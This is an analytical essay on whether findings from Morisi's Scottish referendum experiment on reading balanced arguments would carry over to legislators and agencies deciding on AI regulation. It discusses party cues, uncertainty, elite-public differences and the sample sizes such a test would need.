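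Morisi's data seem at first to contradict this explanation. Among people who reported following the Scottish debate closely in the media, the Yes share was 8% in the control group, 33% in the self-chosen group and 42% in the balanced group. Among those who followed it less, reading didn't raise the Yes share. If new arguments matter most, reading should have had more effect on the people who followed the debate less.

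But, as with the question about household finances, only the control group answered the media questions before reading. In the control group, 42% counted as following the debate closely, compared with 66% in the two reading groups, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p about 0.003). Reading eight texts on independence may have reminded people of coverage they had seen. The subgroups therefore contain different kinds of people, so the result is weak evidence against the novelty explanation.

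A legislator who leads on technology policy and has met dozens of lobbyists probably resembles a Danish voter in the last week of the campaign, while a colleague who works on farming may resemble one at the start. The same balanced file could change the colleague's position without changing the technology lead's, so an experiment on a specialist committee could greatly understate the effect on the rest of the chamber.

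Experienced readers can also react against a bad argument. By the end of the Danish campaign, the media had widely discredited the No side's warning about losses. More educated voters who read this warning in the final week became more likely to vote Yes. Beach and colleagues suggest that these voters concluded the No side had no better arguments. If a research service needs a fourth argument against an AI bill and uses one that members know to be false, it could therefore help the bill.

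### Can policymakers judge AI without party cues?

Readers in Edinburgh judged the arguments without party names attached. Even in the real campaign, party cues were less clear than in a general election. Morisi points out that referendum issues often cut across party lines, as in Scotland, where the Conservatives and Labour campaigned on the same side.

Early AI bills in American states were similar. Jacobson and colleagues studied four that passed between 2019 and 2022, before either party had a settled position on AI. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously to require transparency in the algorithms that help decide which defendants to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that these tools were free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so the sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency instead.

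Legislators split along party lines when a bill touched an older dispute. In 2021, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms, with the vote split by party. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, and no academics testified. A year later, some Republicans who had strongly opposed the insurance law supported a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition. Six academics testified on that bill, all in favour.

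The choice of witnesses may have worked as a party cue for both Colorado bills. In the survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source to listen to on AI, while both parties were equally willing to hear from academics on specific questions. But the bills also differed in subject and in the industries they affected, so the witnesses may have made little difference.

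Research on voters is divided over whether party cues outweigh information about the issue. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns*, Petitpas and Sciarini describe two experiments with different results. In one, by Boudreau and MacKenzie, voters who received substantial information against their party's position moved away from that position. In the other, by Barbieri and others during a Californian campaign, party cues overrode the information. The cues had the most influence on people with weak opinions on the issue and strong ties to a party.

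Many legislators have that combination on AI. They are more attached to their parties than almost any voter, and some have barely thought about the subject. They might therefore consider a balanced file with an open mind until their party's leadership announces a position, then largely ignore the file. The party's position could also change how they judge the file's arguments. Petitpas and Sciarini cite research on Swiss voters who, during a campaign, brought their opinions of the arguments into line with their party's position.

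### Is regulating AI the risky option?

Morisi argued that reading arguments from both sides increases support for the option whose consequences are more uncertain, which in Scotland was independence. To predict how balanced information about AI would affect legislators, a researcher would need to know which option's consequences they find harder to foresee.

Regulation resembles a Yes vote in the Scottish referendum in that it changes the law, and nobody knows exactly what it will cost or whether companies will move elsewhere. Among the 129 state legislators, Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to expect regulation to stifle innovation, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). A legislator may also expect voters to blame her more for a bad law she supported than for harm she failed to prevent.

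Yet AI will keep changing even if legislators vote against a bill, because companies will go on releasing more capable systems, so leaving the law alone may be the less predictable choice. Most of the local officials in the American surveys expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). Between 20% and 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about its effects on inequality, the economy or international conflict. The officials seemed surer about which policies they wanted, but this comparison is weak because the policy questions didn't offer "I don't know" as an answer.

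In an invented example, a legislator rates leaving AI alone at 6 out of 10 and a testing law at 5. She takes off 2 points from the first option because she is so unsure what AI will do, and half a point from the second. The scores become 4 and 4.5, so she backs the law. A balanced file could then change her view in either direction:

- **The file makes AI's future clearer:** she takes off only half a point for uncertainty, so leaving AI alone rises to 5.5 and she turns against the law.
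- **The file shows how widely experts disagree:** she takes off 3 points, so leaving AI alone falls to 3 and she backs the law more firmly.

The second outcome had no obvious parallel in Edinburgh, where Morisi assumed that reading reduced uncertainty. It is quite likely with AI, because a legislator who had never thought about extinction could learn from a good file that experts' estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty.

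The answer probably also depends on the bill. Leaving AI unregulated is probably a more uncertain choice than passing a narrow testing law, because a legislator can read what the law requires but can't know what AI systems will be able to do in three years. A ban on superintelligence is different because its effects on industry and rival countries are very hard to predict. In Denmark, warnings against both Yes and No votes worked early in the campaign, which suggests that people can see either option as dangerous when a subject is new to them.

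How much a policymaker cares about AI might matter too. Edinburgh participants said before reading how much they cared about independence. Among those who cared less, 52% of the two reading groups combined intended to vote No, compared with 22% of the control group, and far fewer of the readers were undecided. Reading seemed to push these people mostly towards the status quo. This is weak evidence at best, because the comparison covers only 51 people and is one of many that Morisi made. If the pattern holds for legislators, those with little interest in AI might respond to a balanced file by voting to leave the law as it is.

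### Do politicians usually respond like the public?

Political scientists have often run the same experiment on politicians or officials and on the public. In a 2022 review, Joshua Kertzer collected 162 such comparisons. The effects on the two groups differed significantly in 39 (24%), or 19 (12%) after he corrected for the number of tests.

That seems to support applying the Edinburgh results to legislators. However, if an experiment's treatment affects nobody, it will also show no difference between elites and the public. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this was true of most of the experiments. Kertzer's main result survived most of their checks, but only 28 treatments clearly affected the public and only 30 clearly affected elites.

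| Comparisons included | Share in which the two groups' responses differed |
|---|---|
| All 162 in the original review | 12% |
| Treatments that clearly affected the public | 43% |
| Treatments that clearly affected elites | 63% |

The last two figures probably exaggerate the differences. Choosing treatments because they had a large measured effect on one group also selects cases where chance inflated that effect, which widens the apparent gap with the other group. The true rate for treatments that work is therefore probably between 12% and 63%, too wide a range to tell whether the Edinburgh effect would carry over.

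Elites and the public had more similar starting points. Among people who had received no treatment, Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' answers. In five experiments, Bram, a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

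Kertzer also attributed many of the gaps between elite and public attitudes to "basic compositional differences", meaning who the elites are rather than what they know (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?*, 2020). Peez, who studies foreign policy opinion, gives education, age and income as examples. If such traits explained all of the gaps, a researcher could estimate how legislators would respond to a balanced file by giving it to the public and reweighting the results to match the legislators' traits.

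On AI, findings about voters may not carry over to politicians. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. Politicians most often thought technology complements workers, and favoured long-term policies. Constituents were more likely to think it replaces workers, and preferred protection against short-term harm. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences in the makeup of the two groups.

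The Canadian surveys measured opinions, not responses to arguments. But readers who start with different beliefs can learn different things from the same information. A politician who assumes that AI helps workers might find the evidence on job losses new, while a constituent who already fears for her job might learn more from the evidence on new jobs. Among the politicians surveyed, those in places with high exposure to earlier automation were more sceptical that technology would bring economic benefits.

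### Staff, party meetings and agencies

Everyone in the Edinburgh reading groups read the arguments and then answered for themselves. In a legislative office, an aide may read the file and the member may see only a summary. If the aide passes on the three arguments she found strongest, her bias in judging them determines what the member reads. An aide with views as firm as the most committed Edinburgh participants' could turn a balanced file into a one-sided briefing even while trying to pick the best arguments.

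In a referendum, each voter who changes her mind changes one vote. Legislatures can magnify or cancel such changes. Suppose a party holds 55 of 100 seats, and its members have agreed to vote together for a bill if at least 28 of them support it. If 26 already do, information that persuades two more raises the party's votes for the bill from 26 to 55. If only 15 support it, the same information could persuade ten more and the party would still not vote together for the bill. The average change of opinion among legislators is therefore a poor guide to whether a bill will pass.

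Agencies are even further from the Scottish case, because officials writing a rule rarely face a yes-or-no choice. If the law requires them to mandate safety tests, they might have to decide whether the rule covers AI systems that cost $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion to train. Four arguments for testing and four against would barely help them choose. Writing no rule is also no longer the safe option, since the agency would be ignoring the law. A researcher measuring how a balanced file affects such officials would have to record how strict a rule they proposed instead of how many supported one.

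### Too few legislators for a simple test

Repeating the Edinburgh experiment with legislators would avoid many of these guesses, but most legislatures are too small. Detecting the 4.6-point gap between self-chosen and balanced information would take about 1,600 people in each group. The table shows the smallest difference researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting if they split each group of policymakers in half and compared the halves' final answers.

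| Participants | People in each half | Smallest detectable difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All members of a 100-seat chamber | 50 | 26 |
| The state legislative offices that answered the AI survey | About 65 | 23 |
| Both houses of the US Congress | About 270 | 11 |
| All members of the House of Commons | 325 | 10 |
| The Canadian local politicians | 550 | 8 |
| All the US state legislators emailed about AI | About 3,680 | 3 |

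Only the group in the last row is large enough, and that assumes everyone takes part. At the response rate of the state survey, researchers would need to invite about 180,000 legislators to recruit 3,200. There are many more local officials, but most of those in the American surveys thought their governments were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

Conversations between legislators may have spread the effects of Zelizer's briefings, and they would make the test even harder. If members of the two groups shared what they had read and this removed a quarter of the difference, the gap would shrink from 4.6 points to about 3.5, and the researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group.
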